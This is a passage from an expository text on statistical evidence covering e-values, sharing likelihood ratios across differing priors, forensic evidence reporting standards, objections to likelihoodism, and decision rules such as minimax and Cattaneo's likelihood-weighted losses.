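A small e-value need not favour the hypothesis. Someone who bet a pound against a success rate of 0.2 in Royall's trial, as though the rate were 0.9, would have about 5p left. She would have lost the rest because 0.9 was a bad guess, and the data still fit 0.5 far better than 0.2. Some e-values are also incoherent, meaning that they can give more evidence against a broad hypothesis than against a narrower one it includes. One example is the numeraire, which Martin Larsson and colleagues proposed in 2025 as the best e-value for a composite hypothesis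 against a simple rival. Universal inference is coherent, but Kenta Takatsu showed in the same year that it can be too cautious even with a great deal of data.

The objection that Chugg and colleagues take most seriously is that one hypothesis has many e-values, depending on how the analyst bets. They reply that analysts also have to choose among p-values and among priors. A theorem from a 2025 book by Aaditya Ramdas and Ruodu Wang helps to explain the variety. Take any e-value for b with an average of exactly 1, and multiply each outcome's probability under b by the e-value of that outcome. The products add up to 1, so they are the probabilities that some hypothesis gives to the outcomes, and the e-value is the likelihood ratio of that hypothesis to b. (If the average is below 1, the e-value is smaller than such a ratio.)

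So 4, 27 and 89 are all legitimate e-values against a success rate of 0.2 from the same 17 patients. A likelihoodist would accept this, because each e-value is a comparison of 0.2 with a different rival. Someone who wants a single figure for the evidence against 0.2, without specifying a rival, has to choose which e-value to use, and her only protection is to choose before she sees the results.

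## Reporting evidence to people with different priors

People who calculate a likelihood ratio often report their findings to others, who may have different priors or have seen different evidence. A posterior probability combines the observation with the speaker's own prior, so listeners who can't separate the two can't use it properly, even though it answers the question most people ask.

### Jane and James

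In *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, Salamon and Rayhawk describe a coin that is either fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time. Jane and James both start out 80% sure that it is fair. Each tosses it five times without the other watching. Jane gets five heads, which raises her probability that the coin is biased from 20% to 65%. James gets four heads and a tail, which raises his to 39%.

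Jane and James can reach the correct posterior by exchanging likelihood ratios. Jane's tosses favour "biased" by 7.6 to 1 and James's by 2.5 to 1, so all ten tosses, nine heads and one tail, favour it by about 19 to 1. This turns their shared prior odds of 1 to 4 into about 4.8 to 1, or a probability of 83%. If they averaged their opinions instead, they would settle somewhere between 39% and 65%.

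The contrast is sharper if Jane also gets four heads and a tail. Both then think there is a 39% chance that the coin is biased, and any weighted average of their opinions is also 39%. But the two sets of tosses together favour "biased" by 2.53 × 2.53, or about 6.4 to 1, so their combined posterior should be 62%.

Multiplying their posterior odds doesn't work either. Each has odds of about 0.63 to 1, and the product is 0.40 to 1, a probability of 29%. This is too low because it includes the prior odds of 1 to 4 twice.

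Salamon and Rayhawk find the same mistake in the use of test scores. A very high score is usually partly luck, so the best guess about a candidate's ability is somewhat closer to the group average than the score is. Suppose the average is 500 and the best guess after one score of 800 is 770. If the candidate retakes the test and scores 800 again, luck is a less likely explanation, and the best guess rises to about 784 (if abilities and errors are normally distributed). Someone who adjusts each score separately and averages the results will still get 770.

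### Working back from a posterior

If James tells Jane only that he is at 39%, she can divide his posterior odds (0.64) by his prior odds (0.25) and find that his tosses favoured "biased" by about 2.6 to 1. (The exact figure is 2.53, and the difference comes from rounding his posterior to 39%.)

Without knowing his prior, she can't tell whether his 39% is evidence for or against a biased coin. The table shows what his 39% would mean to a listener whose own prior is 20%.

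| James's prior for "biased" | Likelihood ratio implied by his 39% | What the listener's 20% should become |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 75% |
| 20% | 2.6 | 39% |
| 39% | 1 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.64 | 14% |

The same thing happens in ordinary conversation. In another of Salamon and Rayhawk's examples, someone says that Jack is moderately trustworthy but not extremely so. If she knows Jack well, a listener who thinks he is extremely trustworthy should trust him less. If she has seen Jack only once, when he behaved extremely well, and is cautious because few people are that trustworthy, the listener should trust him more.

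### Counting the same tosses twice

Jane and James can multiply their ratios because they saw different tosses. If they had watched the same five tosses, they would have only one set of evidence, and the correct posterior would still be 39%, not 62%.

Partial overlap is harder to spot. Suppose each person saw four heads and a tail, but two of the heads were the same tosses. Together they have seen eight different tosses, six heads and two tails. The two shared heads favour "biased" by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, so they should divide the product of their ratios by 2.25, which gives about 2.8 to 1 and a posterior of 42%. They can't make this correction if they exchange only their ratios, because they need to know which tosses each ratio came from.

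People can also double-count their own evidence. According to *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an online post, someone can remember many occasions when the evidence seemed to point the same way, and feel that they have a lot of evidence, without realising that the occasions were all essentially the same one.

### The expert and the court

Courts have a practical reason to separate the likelihood ratio from the prior. A forensic scientist may know how rare a DNA profile is, but the jury hears the alibi and the witnesses. If the scientist knew about a confession and included it in a posterior, jurors who also heard the confession would count it twice. The Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales therefore says in its current guidance on interpreting and communicating evidence, *Forensic science activities* (2026), that experts should not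 see information irrelevant to their task, such as previous convictions.

Suppose that blood at a crime scene matches the suspect's DNA profile, and that an unrelated person would match with probability one in a million. If the suspect left the blood, a match is certain, so the likelihood ratio is a million to one in favour of the suspect having left it. Concluding that there is only one chance in a million that somebody else left it is the transposed conditional, or prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the probability of a match if somebody else left the blood with the probability that somebody else left it, given the match.

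Now suppose that ten million other people could have left the blood, and that before the DNA test each was as likely as he was to have left it. We should expect about ten of them to match by chance. The match therefore raises the odds that the blood is his from 1:10,000,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 9%. If other evidence had already narrowed the field to him and a thousand equally likely people, the same match would make it 99.9% probable that the blood was his.

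The forensic scientist Charles Berger says in an interview for the University of Twente that the mathematician Henri Poincaré made this point in 1906 about a disputed text. Poincaré held that the observation alone could not give the probability that a particular person had written the text. Berger adds that Poincaré's point had no effect on forensic science for a century.

Judges have struggled to say what prior a court should use. In *State v. Skipper*, discussed in *On Rational Jurisprudence* (Dale, 2022), the Supreme Court of Connecticut held that Bayes' theorem conflicts with the presumption of innocence. The court reasoned that presuming innocence might mean a prior of zero for guilt, which no evidence could change. Dale replies that this confuses what a juror believes with how she would vote, since she can think guilt possible and still acquit if she hears no evidence.

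The American judge Richard Posner proposed that jurors should start from even odds. Dale proves that this rule constrains them very little. A juror who starts at 50% can still be ready to convict whatever testimony she hears, if she thinks testimony of every kind is much more probable when the defendant is guilty. Jurors who share a prior may reach different conclusions if they disagree on the likelihoods.

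### What the guidance requires

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) adopted this division of labour in the *ENFSI Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015). Experts must compare at least two hypotheses, usually one from each side, and report the probability of the findings under each, not the probability of the hypotheses. If nobody can propose an alternative, experts must say that they are not assessing the strength of the findings. ENFSI also recommends that experts set the hypotheses, and at least rough probabilities for the possible findings, before the examination. This helps to prevent them from choosing a hypothesis to fit the result.

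The hypotheses must also address what the court wants to know. In one of ENFSI's examples, an expert finds two rare fibres on a victim that are indistinguishable from fibres in the suspect's jacket, but the alleged attack might have been expected to leave many. If the probability of finding two fibres were 1 in 100 after such an attack and 1 in 20 after a brief innocent contact, the finding would favour innocent contact by 5 to 1, however rare the fibres were.

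The Regulator's guidance makes the form of the answer depend on the quality of the data:

- With good and sufficient data, experts should give the ratio itself, to two significant figures if it is 10 or more.
- With limited data that another expert can inspect, they should give a range, such as "between ten and one hundred times more probable", and a verbal equivalent.
- With only personal experience, they should describe the strength of the evidence in words and say that other experts might disagree.

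In the United States, SWGDAM (2025), a working group that advises the FBI on DNA analysis, is stricter about numbers. Laboratories must report a numerical ratio unless the result is below the threshold they have set for excluding someone. They may add a verbal description, but it cannot replace the ratio. SWGDAM also suggests explaining a ratio with the 1/k bound on misleading evidence, which it calls Turing's rule.

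The verbal scales differ a good deal. The European column in the table follows the version in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025).

| Likelihood ratio | European scale | SWGDAM's scale for DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Weak | Limited |
| 32 | Moderate | Limited |
| 500 | Moderately strong | Moderate |
| 5,000 | Strong | Moderate |
| 50,000 | Very strong | Strong |
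| 5 million | Extremely strong | Very strong |

Royall called a likelihood ratio of 32 strong evidence. Experts can make larger errors when they choose the words before the ratio. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* reports that, for one pair of face images, most examiners chose "strong support" for the two showing the same person, although the calculated ratio was only about 27. ENFSI tells experts to choose the words from the ratio, never the reverse.

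Verbal descriptions can also mislead when the ratio is small, because some people take "weak" evidence for a hypothesis as evidence against it. SWGDAM replaced "weak" with "limited" partly for this reason, though it doubts that the change will be enough.

Nobody yet knows which format jurors understand best. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers that tested laypeople and found no answer in them. One way to test understanding is to ask people for their odds before and after they hear the evidence and divide the second by the first, as Jane did with James's 39%. The result, the effective likelihood ratio, shows how strong people took the evidence to be, whatever number the expert gave.

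### Whose likelihood ratio?

Experts who report a likelihood ratio calculate it from their own assumptions. Lund and Iyer (2017) argue in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* that Bayes' theorem gives jurors no reason to multiply their prior odds by an expert's ratio, because the theorem tells people how to combine their priors with their own likelihoods. An expert's ratio may still be useful, but they think experts should show how much it varies across all the models that meet stated standards of reasonableness.

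The variation can be large. Suppose a fragment of glass from a suspect's coat matches a broken window, and its refractive index (a measure of how much it bends light) is four standard deviations from the average for windows in general. To calculate the ratio, the expert needs to know how rare such glass is. It is about 16 times rarer under a normal curve than under a heavier-tailed curve with the same mean and standard deviation (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom). If the heavier-tailed curve gives a ratio of 1,000, the normal curve gives about 16,000. Under either curve, a sample of 100 windows would probably include none so unusual, so it would not show directly how common such glass is.

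The ratio also depends on who else might have left the blood, because "somebody else left the blood" is a composite hypothesis. Suppose the suspect's brother would match with a probability of 1 in 200, and a juror thinks that if the suspect did not leave the blood, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the brother did. For her, the probability of a match if somebody else left the blood is about 0.00005, and the ratio is about 20,000 instead of a million.

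Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, call the original paper's main argument a straw man. They agree that jurors must form their own ratios and say nobody has ever suggested otherwise. In their account, the expert explains how she arrived at her ratio, lawyers cross-examine her, and the jury accepts, rejects or modifies it. She should agree with both sides on the relevant hypotheses and population, ideally before the trial. Gittelson and colleagues approve of checking how much a ratio varies but say experts already do this. They also fear that the criticism will encourage experts without good data to go back to stating flatly that two samples do or don't match.

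Lund and Iyer (2022), in *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*, answer with quotations. In 1992, for example, Bernard Robertson and G. A. Vignaux wrote that an expert should tell the court "my evidence multiplies the odds X times". Robertson was later among the writers who denied that anyone had recommended that jurors use an expert's number as given. The quotation doesn't forbid jurors to question the number, but a juror who heard only that sentence would reasonably think she was supposed to accept it.

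Lund and Iyer propose instead that jurors treat the expert's report as a new observation and ask how probable it would be under each hypothesis. Suppose an expert reports a ratio of a million. In tests with known answers, her method gives ratios that high in 90% of comparisons when the samples have the same source and in 1 in 2,000 when they don't. For a juror who knows only this, the report has a ratio of 0.9 × 2,000, or 1,800. The tests also show that something is wrong with the method, because under the 1/k bound, samples from different sources should give a ratio of a million or more at most once in a million comparisons.

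This is a good reason to publish test results, and Gittelson and colleagues also list validation among the things an expert should explain. The remaining disagreement is partly about whether a ratio has a true value. Gittelson and colleagues hold that it describes the expert's state of knowledge and has no true value. *What should a forensic practitioner's likelihood ratio be?* argues that once the expert has fixed the hypotheses, the population and the measurements, the ratio has a true but unknown value, and that the expert should report how precisely she has estimated it. SWGDAM holds that no calculated value can be assumed to be the true one, and allows laboratories to report an interval.

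Jane and James don't have this problem because "the coin lands heads 75% of the time" determines the probability of every sequence of tosses, so anyone can check their ratios. But "the suspect left the blood" and "somebody else left it" don't determine the probability of a match until someone adds a population, a model and an error rate. Lund and Iyer are right that the report should state these additions, because jurors may accept the measurement but reject one of them.

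### What a scientific paper should publish

Readers of a scientific paper also have different priors, and they usually can't question the researchers. Etz's *Understanding Bayes* describes likelihoods as the bridge from prior to posterior. A paper should therefore give readers enough information to calculate the likelihood of any hypothesis they take seriously.

In Royall's trial, the short report "nine successes in 17 patients, treated as independent with the same success rate" determines the whole likelihood function. A sceptic who starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of a success rate of 0.2 over 0.5 can multiply the odds for 0.5 by the likelihood ratio of 89 and finish with odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of 0.5. Someone interested in 0.4 and 0.7 can compare those rates using the same report.

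Most other summaries lose information. If the researchers used a flat prior, they could report a 99.9% probability that the rate is above 20%. A reader who thought rates close to 20% much more probable than others could not adjust this figure, because it averages over all the rates on each side of 20%. Publishing the whole posterior curve together with the prior is better, since readers can divide the posterior by the prior to recover the likelihood function. But they can't do this where the prior is zero, so if the researchers had ruled out rates above 60% in advance, the curve would contain no information about a rate of 80%.

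An estimate with its standard error is enough when the likelihood function is close to a bell curve, as in the temperature example, but it can mislead in small studies. The estimate in Royall's trial is 0.53 with a standard error of 0.12. A bell curve with those values gives a likelihood ratio of about 41 for the best-fitting rate over 0.2, while the correct ratio is 91.

| What the paper reports | Can readers work out the ratio of 0.5 to 0.2? |
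|---|---|
| "Significant at the 5% level" | No |
| "99.9% probability that the rate is above 20%" | No |
| Estimate 0.53, standard error 0.12 | Roughly (about 40 instead of 89) |
| The posterior curve and the prior | Yes, if the prior is above zero at both rates |
| Nine successes in 17, and the model | Yes |

When a study has several unknown quantities, a likelihood curve for only one of them is not enough. To produce that curve, the researchers must either average over the others, which requires weights, or set them to their best-fitting values, which causes errors when readers multiply curves from separate studies. Publishing the data and the code for the full likelihood function avoids both problems and also helps readers who reject the model.

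Researchers should also report which participants appear in other studies, so that readers don't multiply likelihood ratios from the same patients as if they were independent. They should report every subgroup and outcome they examined, because readers need to know whether a large ratio is just the largest of many.

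## Forming beliefs and deciding when no prior is available

A reader of a good report knows how probable each hypothesis makes the observation, but without a prior she still doesn't know which hypothesis to believe or what to do. Several writers have tried to answer these questions using only likelihoods, or likelihoods and how bad each mistake would be.

### One ace of diamonds

Someone shuffles a deck and turns over the top card, which is the ace of diamonds. A normal deck gives this card a probability of 1/52, and a trick deck of 52 aces of diamonds gives it a probability of 1. The card favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, well above Royall's benchmark for strong evidence, yet hardly anyone would believe that the deck was rigged. Any other card would have favoured a trick deck made up of 52 copies of that card just as strongly.

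Royall replies that evidence is not belief, and that a low prior can outweigh the evidence from the card. For example, someone might assign a trick deck a prior probability of one in 1,000, spread equally over the 52 possible kinds.

| Deck | Prior | Probability of the ace of diamonds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.999 | 1/52 | 0.999 |
| 52 aces of diamonds | 0.00002 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 52 copies of another card | 0.00098 | 0 | 0 |

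The odds of "52 aces of diamonds" against "normal" have risen by a factor of 52, which is the likelihood ratio. But the probability of a normal deck hasn't changed, because the ace ruled out 51 kinds of trick deck and all their probability went to the remaining kind. The same happens with any prior that gives the 52 trick decks equal probability.

Mayo complains in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* that Royall escapes only by appealing to prior beliefs. Royall is being consistent, because he uses the prior to explain what the person believes, not to measure the evidence. But his reply doesn't help someone who has no prior, since she knows the ratio of 52 and can't fill in the rest of the table.

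Barnard's hypothesis that things had to turn out as they did has the same advantage over a fair coin. *St. Augustine's question* (2022), a blog post, points out that milder versions also have an advantage. If a coin lands heads, tails, heads, tails, tails, heads, the hypothesis that only the first toss was bound to land as it did is favored over the fair coin by 2 to 1, and the hypothesis that each toss had a 0.6 chance of landing as it did is favored by about 3 to 1. The post concludes that the law of likelihood always supports the most deterministic hypothesis.

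### The ticket machine

Gandenberger argues in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist* (2016) that there is no good way to get from likelihoods to beliefs or actions without priors. In an earlier version of the argument, *Why I Am Not a Methodological Likelihoodist* (2014), he lists minimal requirements for a rule about which hypotheses to commit to and proves that no rule based purely on likelihoods meets them.

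Tokhadze attacks a seemingly modest rule, which requires only that there is some number r, however large, such that anyone whose total evidence favours a over b by at least r should believe a over b, at least to some degree. He illustrates the problem using a machine that holds ten tickets, numbered 0 to 9. Each time someone switches it on, it selects any number of them, from none to all ten. It may choose at random, with a 50% chance for each ticket, or it may be set to select the same tickets every time.

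On the first trial the machine selects tickets 0, 4, 6 and 8. The probability of this selection is 1/1,024 if the machine is random and 1 if it always selects those four tickets. The likelihood ratio is 1,024 to 1, so for any r up to 1,024 the rule requires the observer to believe that the machine always selects those four rather than that it is random. Raising r doesn't solve the problem, because a machine with more tickets can produce a larger ratio, which exceeds a million with twenty tickets.

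This is absurd, because the observer knew before the trial that one of the 1,024 "same tickets every time" hypotheses would be favored by this margin. If she follows the rule, she can conclude that the machine isn't random without looking at the tickets. If her prior gives the 1,024 hypotheses equal probability, the first trial would leave the probability of "random" unchanged, as with the deck.

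If the machine selects a different set on the second trial, it can't be one that always selects the same tickets. If it selects 0, 4, 6 and 8 again, that result favours the hypothesis that it always selects those tickets by another 1,024 to 1, and this time the observer could have named that hypothesis beforehand. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the machine was random would now think the two possibilities about equally probable.

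Gandenberger describes the wider difficulty as a conflict between three things we want from a method for evaluating hypotheses. He thinks that frequentist methods fail to respect what the data mean as evidence, likelihoodist methods fail to guide belief or action directly, and Bayesian methods rely on inputs that have no basis in evidence.

### Tokhadze's ratio of priors

Tokhadze thinks likelihoodists can answer the ticket machine objection because their rule has two readings. On the strong reading, the same number r works for every pair of hypotheses. On the weak reading, each pair has its own r. The ticket machine refutes only the strong reading. For "random" against "always 0, 4, 6 and 8", we could set r between 1,024 and 1,024 × 1,024 (about a million). The observer would then suspend judgement after the first trial and make up her mind after the second.

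Tokhadze uses the odds form of Bayes' theorem to determine r for a given pair. If the ratio of the prior of a to the prior of b is c, the likelihood ratio must exceed 1/c for a to become more probable than b. So the threshold that varies with context is the reciprocal of the prior odds.

Tokhadze accepts this but argues that a person can judge the ratio of two priors without knowing either one. She may have no idea how probable two theories are, yet see that they are about equally plausible, given their simplicity, explanatory scope and record of predictions. His example is a 2001 brain-scanning study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. People usually approve of diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but not of pushing someone off a bridge to stop it. One hypothesis is that pushing someone provokes more emotion. Another is that people apply a single moral rule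 that gives different verdicts in the two cases. The scans showed more activity in regions associated with emotion when people considered cases like pushing someone. Tokhadze thinks this result was more probable if the first hypothesis was true, and that the two hypotheses were close enough in prior plausibility for us to conclude that the first is now more probable.

This requires less than a full prior in two ways. The ratio of the priors need not be exact, because a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in favor of a makes a more probable than b for anyone whose prior odds for a over b are better than 1 to 1,000. And if other hypotheses are possible, the ratio of the priors doesn't fix how probable a and b are, since each could have a prior of 0.4 or of 0.0001.

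The second saving disappears when a and b are the only possibilities. If a coin must be fair or double-headed, prior odds of 1 to 9 give one hypothesis a prior of 0.1 and the other 0.9. When there are other hypotheses, the saving remains, but the conclusion is only comparative. The bluish-white flame made cerium more probable than cadmium, but the metal was most probably tin. Similarly, a third explanation of the brain scans might fit them much better than either of the two that Tokhadze compares.

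It is also unclear whether people can judge the ratio without considering the whole list. If someone judged each of the 1,024 fixed selections about as plausible as "random", her odds against "random" would be 1,024 to 1 before the machine had selected anything. To avoid this, she has to divide a modest total probability among the fixed selections, which is assigning a prior. Tokhadze admits that in some cases nobody can estimate the ratio without relying on personal opinion. His example is God and a multiverse as explanations of why the constants of physics allow life. Some philosophers find a multiverse stranger than God, while many non-theists would find God stranger.

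His reply therefore refutes the claim that a person needs a separate prior for each hypothesis, but not the claim that she needs something besides likelihoods.

### Sober's advice

Sober is stricter. He says a person should use Bayes' theorem if the prior has empirical support, as a prior based on the incidence of tuberculosis does. Otherwise, he says, "you should change the subject" from what to believe to what the evidence supports.

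This position is consistent and accurately describes what someone with only a likelihood function knows. It avoids the absurd conclusions about the deck and the ticket machine because it draws no conclusion about belief. Its drawback is that it applies so often, since even general relativity and Darwin's theory of evolution lack empirically supported priors. Tokhadze objects that scientific theories would then rarely guide belief. A rough lower bound on the prior would often be enough to form a belief, but Sober's rule would require empirical support for that bound too.

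Avoiding the question is also harder when someone has to act. A physician can refuse to say how probable it is that a patient is ill, but she must either treat him or not.

### The prior at which a decision flips

A doctor can often decide without a definite prior, because one action is best over a wide range of priors. Suppose that treating a healthy person has a loss of 1, missing a case of the disease has a loss of 9, and a correct choice has a loss of 0. If the probability of disease is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for treating and 9p for not treating, so treating is better when p is above 10%.

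The positive result on Royall's diagnostic test multiplies the odds of disease by 47.5. If treatment is justified when the posterior probability of disease is above 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the decision changes at prior odds of 1 to 427.5 (9 × 47.5), a prior of about 0.23%. So if the physician is sure that more than one in 400 people like this patient have the disease, she should treat him, whether the figure is 1% or 30%.

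A negative result has a probability of 0.05 if the patient is ill and 0.98 if he isn't, so it divides the odds of disease by 19.6. The break-even prior is then about 69%. For every prior between 0.23% and 69%, the physician should treat the patient after a positive result and not after a negative one.

| Harm of a missed case, relative to needless treatment | Treat if the probability of disease is above | Break-even prior after a positive result | Break-even prior after a negative result |
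|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1% | 0.02% | 16% |
| 9 times | 10% | 0.23% | 69% |
| 5 times | 17% | 0.42% | 80% |
| A quarter as bad | 80% | 7.8% | 98.7% |

The general formula, when correct decisions cost nothing, is that acting on a is better than acting on b if

P(a) / P(b) > [loss from wrongly acting on a / loss from wrongly acting on b] / likelihood ratio of a to b.

The right-hand side contains no prior, so researchers can publish it for various losses. The reader has to judge whether her prior odds fall above or below it. This judgement is the same kind of information as an interval of priors, but the calculation shows how precise it needs to be. If she can't tell which side her odds fall on, she at least knows what she has to find out. For example, a physician deciding about a rare disease might look for evidence on whether it affects more or fewer than one patient in 400.

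### Repairing clocks without a prior

Some statisticians have looked for decision rules that need no judgement about priors. Giang and Shenoy (2004), in *Decision Making on the Sole Basis of Statistical Likelihood*, compare several on a problem adapted from a textbook. A manufacturer services faulty travel clocks, each either dirty or damaged. Cleaning costs $0.20 and replacing the works costs $0.50. If the repairer cleans a damaged clock, he must then replace the works too, for a total of $0.70. Each customer reports one of three symptoms.

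| Symptom | Probability if dirty | Probability if damaged | Clean first if the prior for "dirty" is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock has stopped | 0.1 | 0.7 | 82.4% |
| It keeps time erratically | 0.4 | 0.2 | 25% |
| It runs only for a limited period | 0.5 | 0.1 | 11.8% |

The last column uses the same method as for the patient. Cleaning first is cheaper on average when the probability that the clock is dirty is above 40%, and the prior needed to reach 40% depends on the symptom. A manufacturer with service records could read off the best policy, while the other rules are for a manufacturer without them.

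The oldest rule is minimax, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed. For each policy, the manufacturer calculates the average cost if a clock is dirty and the average cost if it is damaged, then chooses the policy whose higher average is lowest. If the manufacturer cleans the clocks that haven't stopped and replaces the works of those that have, the average cost is $0.23 for dirty clocks and $0.56 for damaged ones. Replacing the works of every clock costs $0.50 either way. Since $0.50 is less than $0.56, under minimax the manufacturer should replace the works of every clock, whatever its symptoms.

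Wald showed that a minimax policy is also the best policy for some prior, which he called the least favourable one. Here any prior of less than 11.8% for "dirty" leads to the same policy. A manufacturer who uses minimax therefore acts as if at least 88% of faulty clocks were damaged. Giang and Shenoy consider this too cautious.

Minimax decisions can use the data, and statisticians still develop the method. Adusumilli (2026), in *You've Got to Be Efficient*, starts from a likelihood and every possible prior, and allows the likelihood to be somewhat wrong. He shows that the best decisions are then minimax decisions under an altered loss that weights large losses exponentially more. Uncertainty about the prior still leads to a search for the least favourable one.

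### Weighting losses by likelihood

Cattaneo (2005), in *Likelihood-Based Statistical Decisions*, modifies minimax to take the observation into account. The modified rule multiplies an action's loss under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's relative likelihood, scores the action by the largest of these products, and chooses the action with the lowest score. If the observation is equally probable under every hypothesis, the rule is the same as ordinary minimax.

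For an erratic clock, the relative likelihood is 1 for "dirty" and 0.5 for "damaged". Cleaning first gives products of 0.20 × 1 = 0.20 and 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.35, and its score is the larger of these, 0.35. Replacing the works gives products of 0.50 and 0.25, so its score is 0.50. Cleaning has the lower score, so the repairer should clean the clock first. By the same calculation, he should clean clocks that run for a limited period and replace the works of those that have stopped.

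The rule can also start from the set of all priors, from which the generalized Bayes rule never reached a useful conclusion. Cattaneo multiplies the expected loss under each prior, once updated on O, by the probability that the prior gave to O. The product is the prior-weighted average of likelihood times loss over the hypotheses. Across all priors, the largest such average equals the largest value of likelihood times loss for any single hypothesis. So the score takes account of every prior, but priors that made O improbable count for little.

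That is how the rule gets a definite answer from total ignorance. It is also the rule's main weakness, because a prior that made O improbable may be correct. With two simple hypotheses and no loss for correct decisions, the rule always chooses the same action as a person with even prior odds. Under this rule, the physician should treat a patient who tests positive unless needless treatment is more than 47.5 times as bad as a missed case. But treatment is the wrong decision if one person in 1,000 has the disease and a missed case is only five times as bad as needless treatment.

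Equal prior odds do not explain the rule's choices when there are more hypotheses. Suppose a rash could come from any of eleven infections. The first infection causes the rash with probability 0.5, and each of the others with probability 0.3. One drug cures only the first infection, another cures only the other ten, and choosing the wrong drug is equally bad either way. The relative likelihoods are 1 and 0.6, so the first drug has the lower score and the rule chooses it. But if all eleven infections are equally common, the patient has the first with a probability of only 14%, and the first drug would fail six times out of seven. Because the rule takes the largest product instead of a sum, dividing "fair coin" into fifty designs can't change its decision, which is an advantage. But the rule also ignores the number of infections, which does matter here.

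Another drawback is that the rule conflicts with expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice, in which people maximise the average value of outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Cattaneo points out that adding the same amount to every loss can change which action the rule selects. Suppose a test is negative and a missed case is 100 times as bad as needless treatment. The relative likelihood of disease is 0.051, so not treating scores 5.1 and treating scores 1. The rule selects treating because it has the lower score. Now suppose the visit adds a loss of 10 for the patient, whatever the physician does. Treating scores 11, and not treating scores 10, the larger of 110 × 0.051 and 10 × 1. The rule now selects not treating, although the added loss is the same for both actions.

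Cattaneo replies that statisticians usually interpret losses as relative quantities, so only the ratios between losses matter, and adding the same amount to every loss changes those ratios. If they start from utilities, they can define the loss of an action as its regret, the difference between its result and the best result available under the same hypothesis. The charge for the visit then cancels out.

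*Likelihood decision functions* (Cattaneo, 2012) compares this rule with two simpler ones. One is to act as though the best-fitting hypothesis were true, which Cattaneo thinks may be too optimistic about how good the best fit is. The other is to discard every hypothesis whose relative likelihood is at or below some cut-off and apply minimax to the rest. After the same negative test, with no charge for the visit, a cut-off of 1/8 discards the disease hypothesis, so the physician shouldn't treat, but a cut-off of 1/32 keeps it, so she should. The likelihoods don't determine the cut-off, so someone has to choose it.

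Cattaneo also lets people include prior information as a prior likelihood function, as though it came from earlier data. A physician who gave "ill" and "healthy" prior likelihoods in the ratio of 1 to 999 would get the right answer for the rare disease, but a physician without a prior wouldn't know that ratio.

### Rating outcomes by gambles

Giang and Shenoy try to justify their rule from axioms like those John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. They ask a person to imagine a gamble in which an arbiter secretly picks one of two hypotheses by an unknown method and generates an observation from it. The person sees the observation and says how much she would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the first hypothesis is true and nothing if the second is.

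If she would pay $0.80 when the observation favours the first hypothesis by 4 to 1, an outcome worth 0.8 corresponds to the pair (1, 0.25), where the first number is a relative likelihood for the best possible outcome and the second is one for the worst. She evaluates an action by multiplying each outcome's pair by the relative likelihood of the hypothesis that leads to it, then keeping the largest number in each position. A higher first number or a lower second number makes the action better.

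An erratic clock is either dirty, with likelihood 1, or damaged, with likelihood 0.5. The value of an action is 1 minus its cost in dollars, so cleaning first is worth 0.8 if the clock is dirty and 0.3 if it is damaged. Each value v becomes a pair by dividing v and 1 − v by the larger of the two, which gives (1, 0.25) and (0.43, 1). Multiplying each pair by its likelihood gives (1, 0.25) and (0.21, 0.5), and taking the larger number in each position gives (1, 0.5) for cleaning first. Replacing the works is worth 0.5 in either case, which corresponds to (1, 1). Cleaning first is better because its pair has the same first number and a smaller second number.

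The prices contain a prior, which Giang and Shenoy call the implicit prior. When the evidence is 4 to 1, $0.80 is a fair price for a ticket only if the prior odds were even. A more pessimistic person might pay only $0.50, which corresponds to a prior of 0.2 for the hypothesis under which the ticket pays. If the repairer's prices all reflect that prior, the pairs change, and the rule requires him to replace the works of erratic clocks too.

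| Policy | Stopped | Erratic | Runs for a limited period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost if 10% of faulty clocks are dirty | Replace | Replace | Replace |
| Lowest average cost if 20% are dirty | Replace | Replace | Clean |
| Lowest average cost if 50% are dirty | Replace | Clean | Clean |
| Lowest average cost if 90% are dirty | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Minimax | Replace | Replace | Replace |
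| Cattaneo's weighted losses | Replace | Clean | Clean |
| Giang and Shenoy, implicit prior 0.5 | Replace | Clean | Clean |
| Giang and Shenoy, implicit prior 0.2 | Replace | Replace | Clean |

Giang and Shenoy's rule agrees with the policy that is best for the widest range of priors (25% to 82.4%), but they warn against reading too much into this because the agreement depends partly on how they converted money into pairs.

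Their axioms also weaken one of the main principles of expected utility, that replacing an option in a gamble with a strictly better one makes the gamble strictly better, provided the option has some chance of coming up. On their theory the replacement can't make the gamble worse, but it may not make it better. Suppose a supplier offers a $0.10 refund whenever an erratic clock turns out to be only dirty. The pair for that outcome changes from (1, 0.25) to (1, 0.11), but the value of cleaning stays at (1, 0.5), because the 0.5 comes from the chance that the clock is damaged. The repairer should therefore be indifferent to the refund, although anyone who gave "dirty" a prior above zero would want it.

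Minimax and Cattaneo's rule lead to opposite decisions for someone who has seen ten heads and can take or refuse a bet that pays £1 if the coin is double-headed and costs £100 if it is fair. Under minimax she should refuse, even after a thousand heads, because the possible loss of £100 is larger than the missed gain of £1. Under Cattaneo's rule she should accept, because accepting has the lower score, 100/1,024 or about 0.1, compared with 1 for refusing. If the coin came from the barrel with a billion fair ones, she will almost certainly lose £100 by accepting. If someone chose the coin by tossing another coin, accepting is right, because it gains about 90p on average.
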